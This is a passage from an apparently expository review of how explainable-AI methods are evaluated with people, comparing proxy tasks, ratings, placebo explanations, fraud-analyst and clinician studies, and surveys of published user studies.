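The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, which warns that proxy tasks can mislead. A researcher who looked only at proxy-task accuracy would have predicted no difference between the explanations in the decision task. That prediction was right for overall accuracy and failed only for the cases in which the AI was wrong.

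The proxy task was also a rather weak test of forward simulation. Participants knew the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored 75% by always giving the true answer and ignoring the explanations. They averaged 64%. Hase and Bansal used balanced cases to prevent this shortcut, but the food study did not. We can't tell from the food study whether a better simulation test would have detected the advantage of the examples.

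The ratings also complicate a simple reading of the results. Proxy participants preferred the examples, which were also the explanations that helped people most when the AI was wrong. Participants in the decision task preferred the other design, so choosing by their ratings would have meant rejecting the design that was better at exposing errors. With only two designs, the agreement between proxy ratings and error correction could easily be luck, but it means that the clearest failure in the data is in the decision-task ratings.

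The examples' advantage of 15 percentage points on AI errors was also small, amounting to less than half an answer per person, because each participant saw only three errors with each kind of explanation. Its practical value depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved as they did in the study, examples would do better overall only when the AI's accuracy was below about 83%. Above that, ingredient lists would do better because of their three-point lead on correct advice, although that lead may be due to chance.

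These results are not evidence against using lay participants, since both groups were online workers and both dealt with a simulated AI. Even in what the researchers call the "actual" task, nobody was choosing a meal to eat. The comparison therefore isolates, at most, the choice of task and measure. The same objection would apply to a study in which doctors guess a model's output, but not to one in which volunteers make decisions.

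Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with an almost identical set-up and report that the same main results were significant again. This makes a fluke less likely, but it does not show whether the reversal would hold with a different laboratory, subject or type of explanation.

They also did not tell researchers to give up cheap evaluation, since realistic studies are expensive and could slow the field down. Instead, they asked for research into why the results differ, to find low-burden methods that correctly predict what happens once people use a system. Two years later, Rong and colleagues were still asking for proxy tasks with a verified connection to real ones.

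### When the same people predict and decide

An older set of experiments avoids the problem of comparing two separate groups. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first two of their four experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Each person therefore did a proxy task and a decision task on the same cases.

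The researchers changed only how they presented the model. It used either two features or eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People shown the visible two-feature model could see that it added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. All four versions made identical predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

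In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people predicted the visible two-feature model's outputs much better than those of the other versions. But they followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates. Their own price estimates were about equally accurate with all four versions.

The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

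The model that people predicted best in the proxy task did not help them on ordinary cases, and showing a model's workings did some harm on an unusual one. The two tasks did agree on the worst design. People found the visible eight-feature model the hardest to predict, and in both experiments they also made the least accurate price estimates with it, though the researchers noticed this afterwards and had not planned to test it. A forward-simulation study would have rightly rejected the worst of the four designs but overrated the one it ranked first. This fits the view of Baer and colleagues, who treat forward simulation as a minimal requirement and not as a forecast of how well people will work with an AI.

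When the same people do both tasks, the first can influence the second. Participants could still see their guess about the model's prediction when they set their own price. Those who understood the model had guessed a high figure for the three-bathroom apartment and may have stayed close to it, so the proxy task could have caused some of the poor decisions it was supposed to predict.

The last two experiments help to distinguish between the possible causes. In the third, 1,000 participants priced every apartment before hearing about a model, and could revise their estimates later. This time, people who saw the model's workings corrected it as well as the others did. The fourth, with 800 participants, dropped the simulation task, and seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting the model, so guessing its output was not the whole cause. The harm largely disappeared when a message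 warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The coefficients seem to have distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

Attention may explain this result too, but in a different way from the food study. In the food study, people supposedly neglected the explanation and so missed what they could have learned from it about the AI's mistake. In the apartment study, they seem to have missed the problem because the explanation took up attention they needed for the case itself. Making people study explanations more closely might help in the first situation but do nothing, or make things worse, in the second. A proxy task that forces people to attend to explanations could therefore overstate or understate how much explanations help with real decisions.

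### What ratings predict

Later experiments have mostly compared performance with subjective measures, such as ratings of trust or helpfulness, rather than with forward simulation. The evidence about ratings is therefore broader than the evidence about proxy tasks, and covers more kinds of AI.

Ratings predict some behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with an AI, participants who trusted the system more also followed its recommendations more often (correlation 0.425). But following advice improves people's accuracy only if the advice is better than their own decision would have been. When an AI is far more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them agree with it will raise their scores, so trust will look like a good predictor of performance.

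This complicates one of the more encouraging results of the food study. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% when they also saw explanations. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. The gain from adding explanations may have come from people judging the advice better or just accepting more of it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) raises the same doubt about an earlier experiment in which explanations had seemed to help. Participants in that experiment had become more willing to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and they scored higher because the AI was much better than they were. In the paper's own experiment, explanations of individual predictions improved neither people's accuracy nor their sense of when to trust the AI.

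Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, dealt with this by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer.

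These averages combined two opposite effects. With beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. With book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they had learned to rely on it less.

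Participants nevertheless valued some of these explanations. The most popular version for beer reviews showed passages that one of the researchers had picked by hand, and added a counterargument when the AI was unsure. With this version, 70% of participants called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% when the AI showed only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT, where the explanations were also human-written. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any of these cases. The researchers had not planned the comparisons of usefulness ratings and did not test them for significance, so the size of the preference is less certain than the lack of an accuracy gain.

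People may also be poor judges of which explanations help them predict a model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with correct counterfactual predictions. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables of personal data. A modest relationship is therefore still possible. The study had no decision task, so it can't show whether the ratings would have predicted decisions.

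### Persuasive explanations and placebos

Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that few of them could solve, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was correct. There were five conditions, with 25 participants in each.

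One group saw an explanation that argued for the model's answer. In 83% of cases, they said it helped them understand how the AI had reached that answer, and they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Both figures were the highest in the study. A second group saw arguments both for and against the answer. They found these helpful in 72% of cases and accepted 47% of the wrong answers. A third group saw the model's full reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and found it helpful in only 57% of cases. Yet their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as the second group's and slightly above the first group's 58.3%.

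The differences in overall accuracy are too small to rank the designs confidently. Each group made about 200 judgements, so a difference of two percentage points is about four answers. The 11-point gap in accepting wrong answers is more informative, though it is based on only about 100 judgements per group.

The link between perceived helpfulness and accuracy also changed direction depending on the kind of explanation. With two-sided arguments, people judged correctly 64% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 51% when they didn't. With reasoning traces, they judged correctly 56% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 67% when they didn't. People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, so their ratings mostly measured how convincing the trace was.

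A placebo explanation is a stricter test of ratings because the researcher knows in advance that it contains nothing useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim American Social Security benefits. After each practice case, one group got a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group got a placebo, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. A third got no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

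People who had read the useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebos and 2.87 for those who had read no explanation. The difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant, but those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A researcher could not have distinguished the useful explanations from the placebos by satisfaction ratings alone.

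Participants who said that practice had prepared them well, or that the explanations had given them insight, tended to make smaller errors (correlations of −0.39 and −0.32). But they gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus after every choice, so they may have been reporting how well they knew they had done. Neither rating differed significantly between the useful explanations and the placebos either, which is the comparison a designer needs.

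Chen and Talwalkar report a similar result from their group's work with volunteers who matched conference papers to suitable reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, but their decisions were significantly worse than those of people who saw none. The group found no benefit among professional fraud analysts either.

### A case where ratings and accuracy agree

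Ratings do not always mislead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results on two kinds of problem. In the first study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

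The researchers then gave LSAT questions to 80 other people, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answers and 72.5% right when they also saw explanations written by a language model, which was better than the AI alone. With the explanations, they followed more of the correct advice and replaced more of the wrong advice with the right answer (47.5% compared with 27.5%). They also gave these explanations the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust.

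The ratings disagreed below first place. People got 55.5% right with explanations written by human experts and 47.0% with a display of the AI's probabilities. They rated their understanding of the AI higher with the expert explanations, matching the order of their scores, but rated their trust higher with the probabilities. Each group had 20 people, so the order of the lower places is uncertain.

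The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no significant benefit from them over showing the AI's confidence. The LSAT alone therefore can't explain the newer result, and something about the language model's explanations probably mattered. Perhaps readers can check each step of a written argument against a logic question, whereas a description of a visual puzzle is harder to check. Cohen and colleagues did not test this possibility directly.

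Written explanations also do not reliably help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change well within chance. If a study had reported only trust, or only agreement with an AI that was usually right, the explanations would have looked successful, even though neither measure shows whether people got better at recognising mistakes.

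## Studies of professionals at work and the case for abandoning simplified studies

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public, doing tasks with little at stake. Two linked studies tested explanations on professional fraud analysts instead. The same three analysts reviewed real purchases from the same online retailer in both studies, but the researchers drew different conclusions from each.

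### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 purchases

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used the retailer's working fraud-prevention system. A model gives every purchase a risk score, the system handles the clear cases automatically, and human analysts decide the uncertain ones. An analyst looks at details such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the customer's last transaction, then approves or declines the purchase.

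In the first stage, the analysts saw only the purchase data. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, with red for those that raised the suspicion of fraud and green for those that lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees), and all used the same layout. The researchers knew which purchases were fraudulent and chose a sample in which half were.

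With the data alone, the analysts got 62.0% of cases right and averaged 59.5 seconds per case. Adding the model's score cut the time to 44.6 seconds, but accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance level. With explanations, accuracy rose to 56.5% for TreeInterpreter, 58.6% for LIME and 59.7% for SHAP. Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations made up for some of the harm done by the score but still left the analysts worse off than with no model.

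The gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the largest gain from an explanation was under nine points.

### Counting money instead of mistakes

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, including several members of the first team, then redesigned the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They objected that the earlier set-up differed from the analysts' job in ways that could change the result. Only about 15% of the purchases that reach the analysts are fraudulent. Analysts can also escalate a suspicious case to a senior colleague, which the first study did not allow. And a wrong decision matters more to the retailer when the item is expensive.

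The new study restored the 15% rate and the option to escalate. Each of its seven conditions had 500 purchases that the analysts had not seen before. Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

In place of accuracy, the researchers used a measure they called percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

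PDR = Σᵢ vᵢ [ (β + δλ) · FPᵢ + α · FNᵢ ] / Σᵢ vᵢ (1 + λ) · Lᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of purchase i in dollars. FPᵢ is 1 if the analyst declined a legitimate purchase, FNᵢ is 1 if the analyst approved a fraudulent one, and Lᵢ is 1 if the purchase was legitimate. These three are 0 otherwise. The customer's future business is worth λ times the current purchase. If the analyst wrongly declines a purchase, the retailer loses the sale with probability β and the customer with probability δ. An approved fraud costs α times the value of the purchase, which covers the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud.

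The researchers set λ at 3, β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and α at 3 after analysing the data and consulting the analysts. A legitimate $100 purchase is then worth $400 to the retailer, including the customer's future business. Declining it costs $80 on average ($50 for the sale and $30 for the future business), while approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. A missed fraud therefore costs almost four times as much as a false alarm on a purchase of the same value.

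| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
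| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

Regret was slightly higher with all three explanation methods than with the score alone, though not significantly, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts significantly, by 16 and 14 seconds per purchase.

The choice of measure mattered, since LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven conditions but the worst regret. Someone who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would have caught no fraud.

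The researchers treated every escalated case as correctly decided, but the times in the table include an assumed ten minutes per escalated case for the senior colleague's work. This assumption accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save, and for about six of the 16 seconds that SHAP appeared to add.

Real explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. The share of decisions they said they were sure of was more than ten percentage points higher than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant explanations did not have this effect, and the analysts rated the information in those conditions much lower. Their ratings therefore distinguished real explanations from placebos, unlike the satisfaction ratings in the experiment by Shymanski and colleagues. But the difference between real explanations and placebos had no visible effect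 on the retailer's finances.

### Why the two studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, and attribute the difference to their more realistic design. They say the earlier study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant. So neither study found a reliable effect on the main question, whether explanations improve decisions beyond what the score alone achieves.

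The studies disagree more sharply about the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost six in the second. Each team counted its result as significant, although the first used a looser threshold.

The new measure and the lower fraud rate do not seem to explain the change on their own. If we apply the later weights and the 15% fraud rate to the error rates that Jesus and colleagues published, assuming all purchases have the same value, regret is 13.8% with the score alone and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations. The explanations still look helpful. This calculation is rough, because analysts may behave differently when half of their cases are fraudulent, but it suggests that the analysts' decisions changed between the studies, not only how the researchers scored them.

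The two studies' results may have differed because the analysts could escalate difficult cases the second time and had already used the explanations in the first study. Chance may also have played a part, since the first study's score condition had only 200 purchases, which gave its accuracy a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. The researchers changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which mattered.

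Both studies also have a problem with the order of the conditions. With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't assign different people to different conditions, so everyone went through the stages in the same sequence. In the second study, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then, which would make the placebos look faster. The results on speed held up after they used statistical models to adjust for differences between the analysts, but that adjustment can't remove the effect of order or show how other analysts would have behaved.

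Restoring the real fraud rate also made the results less precise. At 15%, a condition with 500 purchases contains about 75 frauds, while the first study had about 150 frauds among the 300 purchases for each explanation method. With so few frauds, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions in the share caught is about 16 percentage points. The share of frauds the analysts caught was 11 points lower with SHAP than with the score alone. That difference could be chance or a serious harm, but the data make a large benefit unlikely.

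Both experiments count as application-grounded under Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy, since real analysts judged real purchases. That label alone would have given a reader no reason to prefer either experiment or to expect their findings about the score to differ.

### The case for abandoning simplified studies

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude from their results that a study of an explanation's practical value needs the real task, measures that reflect the organisation's goals, real data from the setting, real users with the relevant expertise, and a sound way of isolating what the explanation adds. They argue that results from simplified settings do not generalise to real use. Their list of unsuitable tasks includes forward simulation, estimating house prices and answering LSAT questions, and so covers most of the experiments in the previous section.

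The argument starts from why people want explanations. A retailer buys an explanation tool to lose less money to fraud. Its analysts don't have to predict the fraud model's score, and few people in any job do. Good results on forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, are therefore useful to the retailer only if they go with better decisions. The food study by Buçinca and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that they do.

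Replacing professionals with volunteers is a separate problem because volunteers lack the knowledge that lets an analyst spot when the model has given too much weight to a harmless detail. Replacing the data or the measure can also change the result, as LIME's high accuracy and high regret show. Researchers could in principle correct for all these substitutions, but they would need to know how large each effect is, and measuring that requires the realistic study they were trying to avoid.

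Other researchers share parts of this view. Jesus and colleagues wrote that results from mocked-up tasks can't be generalised to real tasks with high responsibility. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants had no relevant knowledge of the task, such as people without medical training judging predictions of breast cancer. This is stricter than giving such studies less weight, but it applies to studies with unqualified participants, not to simplified tasks in general.

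Chen and Talwalkar, who also co-authored the second fraud study, take a milder position. They regard studies with real users as the ideal and think researchers should finish with one. But they recommend first using cheaper, noisier tests to narrow down the methods, provided the tests relate to the intended use.

The fraud studies are weaker evidence for abandoning simplified studies entirely than they may seem. Neither included a simplified task, such as asking volunteers to judge the same purchases or asking the analysts to predict the model's score, so they can't show that one would have given the wrong answer.

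Some simplified studies would have predicted the main result fairly well. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, and when Chen and Talwalkar's group had volunteers match papers to reviewers, people valued explanations that did not improve their decisions. Similarly, the analysts in the fraud study became more confident but did not reduce the retailer's losses. The simplified studies used decision tasks with lay participants, so their agreement with the fraud study counts against rejecting every study without experts, but it does not support forward simulation.

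The second fraud study also left out parts of the job. The analysts judged old purchases, so their decisions had no effect on any customer. In interviews afterwards, they said that they learn from feedback at work, and that its absence from the study was an important difference. They also wanted to know how the highlighted features matched past decisions, which the explanations did not show. An analyst who received feedback for several months might learn when a particular explanation is worth reading, or might stop reading explanations altogether. Amarasinghe and colleagues list this as future work. By their own standard, then, a more realistic experiment could overturn their result, and it is hard to say how realistic a study must be before it can be trusted.

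### Recent studies of clinicians

Researchers in medicine have begun to test explanations on practising clinicians, but such tests are still uncommon. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found none that examined whether explanations influenced clinical decisions.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professional sleep scorers, who mark arousals in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began. The "black-box" version gave only these suggestions, while the transparent version added confidence scores, the threshold for making a suggestion, and feature attributions showing which signals had mattered.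 Depending on the condition, the scorers used the AI from the start or worked alone first and then used it to check their results.

When the scorers used the AI as a check, they performed about 30% better on individual arousals with the transparent version than with the black box, but the transparent version also took them longer. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

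This looks like a clear success for transparency, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so an easier recording could explain part of the gain. The researchers adjusted for how well the AI had done on each recording, but people may find a recording easy or hard for other reasons. The transparent version also combined several kinds of information, and the confidence scores may have helped more than the feature attributions.

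The result also depends on which labels the scorers are compared with. The 30% figure comes from comparing them with the hospital labels used to train the AI. Against a consensus of several human scorers, AI assistance did not improve their average F1 score, which combines the share of true arousals found with the share of marked arousals that were true. It was 0.57 both with and without the AI. With the AI, the scorers found more of the arousals but also marked more false ones. They added many of the AI's suggestions and seldom deleted their own marks, and the transparent version led them to add more. The explanations may therefore have made people agree with the AI more often, which would bring their scoring closer to the labels it was trained on.

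Kraft and colleagues also built the consensus largely from the same participants' unaided work, which gave the scorers an advantage when they worked alone. The scorers agreed very little with one another, so the right answer was unclear even though the experts, recordings and task were real. The fraud researchers did not have this problem because they knew how each purchase had turned out.

A much larger experiment found a benefit from explanations written by a language model, GPT-4. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. The experiment randomly assigned each of them to work without AI, with a diagnosis from GPT-4, with its list of five possible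 diagnoses, or with a diagnosis and its step-by-step reasoning.

The group that saw the reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a diagnosis without the reasoning. The second difference isolates the effect of the explanation, and it was only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

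Part of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, and the group that saw the reasoning still did better. But when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help could make the most difference. It also leaves out the cases where one group received a better answer than another.

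The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of possible diagnoses, because radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice in well over half of cases. But radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw the plain diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting errors. This is useful when the AI is usually right, but it would be less reassuring in a hospital where the AI was wrong more often.

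Experience may also determine who benefits. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and explains each recommendation. Eight clinicians chose doses without the AI, with its recommendations alone, and with its explanations as well. Junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with the full system, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because they already knew most of the information it provided. Both groups became more confident.

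He and colleagues had worked with three specialists to revise the explanations until they agreed with accepted medical knowledge. The revisions probably make the explanations easier to use, but they could also hide cases where the model relied on something a doctor would reject. If so, the senior clinicians' extra confidence would be a drawback, since their doses were not noticeably better.

Another study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, produced a result closer to the fraud result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rates this study among the most reliable in its field. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the AI's answer,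 as it usually had with members of the public.

These studies don't settle whether explanations help clinicians. They differ in the type of explanation, the quality of the AI and the experience of the participants, any of which could explain why some found a benefit and others didn't. The only one with around a hundred professionals used short published cases instead of patients on a ward, and Spitzer and colleagues themselves say that field experiments are still needed. Insisting on all four requirements set by Amarasinghe and colleagues would mean setting aside the largest experiment and relying on groups of eight.

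### The price of using only realistic studies

Getting access to professionals is harder than paying for their time. The three analysts in the second fraud study spent roughly 45 hours in total on decisions across all seven conditions, or about 15 hours each, and Kraft and colleagues paid their eight sleep scorers €300 each. But the three analysts were the only ones available for that retailer, and Chen and Talwalkar report that fitting the study around the analysts' normal work caused many logistical problems. Many sleep scorers refused to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that they would be giving away their expertise. The eight who agreed may have been more favourable to AI than the rest of their profession, which would make their willingness to adopt the system less informative.

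Online studies can be much larger. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) recruited 4,302 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. With a sample this large, researchers can detect small effects and see whether they vary between groups of people. But the result doesn't show that radiologists would benefit, and a study of eight radiologists couldn't detect an effect of that size. So researchers often have to either accept a very imprecise estimate for professionals or study lay people instead.

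Realistic studies are also not necessarily better designed. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study in which five anaesthetists used an AI with explanations to predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with the system than without it, but the researchers didn't test the AI's predictions without explanations, so the gain could have come entirely from the predictions. Of the medical imaging studies with a low risk of bias, the one the reviewers considered most rigorous randomly assigned 118 non-experts to different explanations.

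The results of even a well-designed trial at one site may not apply elsewhere. The fraud result covers three feature-attribution methods, one model and one retailer, and only cases where the model was unsure. A bank with a different model and more experienced analysts could reasonably doubt that it applies there. If every organisation needed its own trial of every method, researchers would learn slowly, and some results would be out of date when published. When Spitzer and colleagues published their experiment in April 2026, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4 with newer models that make different mistakes.

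This makes it more practical to run simplified studies first, as Chen and Talwalkar propose, than to abandon them. For example, after popular explanation methods failed in their group's work on matching papers to reviewers, the researchers worked with an expert in peer review on a different aid, which highlights similar passages in the submitted paper and the reviewer's profile. Volunteers did better with this aid than with either the earlier explanations or no highlights, and the group planned to test it next in more realistic conditions. The simplified study gave them a reason to spend experts' time on this design rather than the others. The group has also tried simulated users as a first filter on the fraud task.

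Screening explanation methods with simplified studies can still eliminate good ones. If volunteers can't understand an explanation because it depends on professional knowledge, researchers will reject the method before any professional sees it, and the later trial can't correct that mistake. A method that passes only because volunteers find it persuasive will waste some of the professionals' time, but the trial should expose the problem. Researchers who screen methods this way therefore need to worry most about the ones they reject, particularly those meant for experts.

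## What reviews of published user studies reveal

A study with volunteers can mislead for two reasons. The task may have too little to do with the real one, and running the study more carefully won't fix that. Or the researchers may have run the study badly, with too few participants, a leading question or no sensible comparison for the explanation, which they could fix without recruiting doctors. Reviews of many studies can show how common bad practice is and whether badly run studies report better results for explanations.

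### How many papers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or something similar. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people.

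Those 128 papers make up 0.7% of everything the search found, but 54% of the on-topic papers that mentioned human testing. The title uses the lower figure, which is right only if none of the 18,001 papers the researchers didn't read contained a human study, and that is hard to believe. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study". An abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched unless it also used one of the other phrases.

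Other counts suggest that the true share is several times higher. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues reported for three machine-learning conferences comes to about 68 papers in two years, more than half of what Suh and colleagues counted over a decade. Nauta and colleagues found user evaluations in one in five papers.

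Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would rise only to 7%. They are right that testing on people is the exception by either count, but papers without a human study are not evidence of whether human studies work. Of the 109 papers that mentioned human testing but did none, some argued that a method explainable by design needed no test, and others compared their method's output with labels that people had written earlier.

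### How researchers run the studies they publish

Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed were hard to reproduce, lacked a baseline or placebo explanations, and did not discuss their limitations. Most also used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to the real ones. Only this last problem concerns simplification. Researchers could fix the others in a study with volunteers and an invented task, and a hospital trial can have the same faults. The study of anaesthetists, for example, had no condition with the AI's predictions alone.

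Even a group that sees the AI's advice without explanations is not always a sufficient comparison. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none, unless it is obviously false. A placebo group is a stricter comparison and costs very little to add to an online study. Shymanski and colleagues would have had no reason to doubt their satisfaction ratings without one.

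Suh and colleagues also found more basic problems. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants, and many didn't describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Many used college students to test tools for pilots, doctors or security experts. Some asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought a method was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an alternative with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

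Such questions hardly count as simplified tasks, because no doctor's job includes deciding whether a list of symptoms is "explainable". They are evidence against asking people for their opinion of a method, but not against forward simulation or decision tasks. Suh and colleagues also criticise papers that relied on two or three experts, but that objection applies equally to the most realistic research, such as the fraud experiments, which had three analysts.

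The questions in user studies may not measure what researchers think they measure. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that very few studies in human-computer interaction check whether a question captures the property it is meant to. A question meant to measure understanding might mostly measure whether people liked the explanation. Researchers also don't agree on the properties. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that Timo Speith described a review of the field at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. The review covered 160 publications, which had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. Many of the terms overlapped or were ambiguous, so two studies of "understandability" may have measured different things.

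Researchers also tend to describe their results too broadly. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) distinguishes claims about what "people prefer" from claims about what "participants preferred", and classifies 94 papers with quantitative studies as making the broader kind of claim. This is a fault in the write-up, and the experiment itself may be sound.

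### Participants with little at stake

A participant recruited online loses nothing by misjudging a loan application or a scan. A friend or student of the researchers may want the method to do well, and readers can't allow for this if the paper doesn't describe who took part. Researchers can give participants a small stake by paying for good answers, as Shymanski and colleagues did in their retirement task. This gives people a reason to concentrate, but it doesn't make them accountable to a patient for the result.

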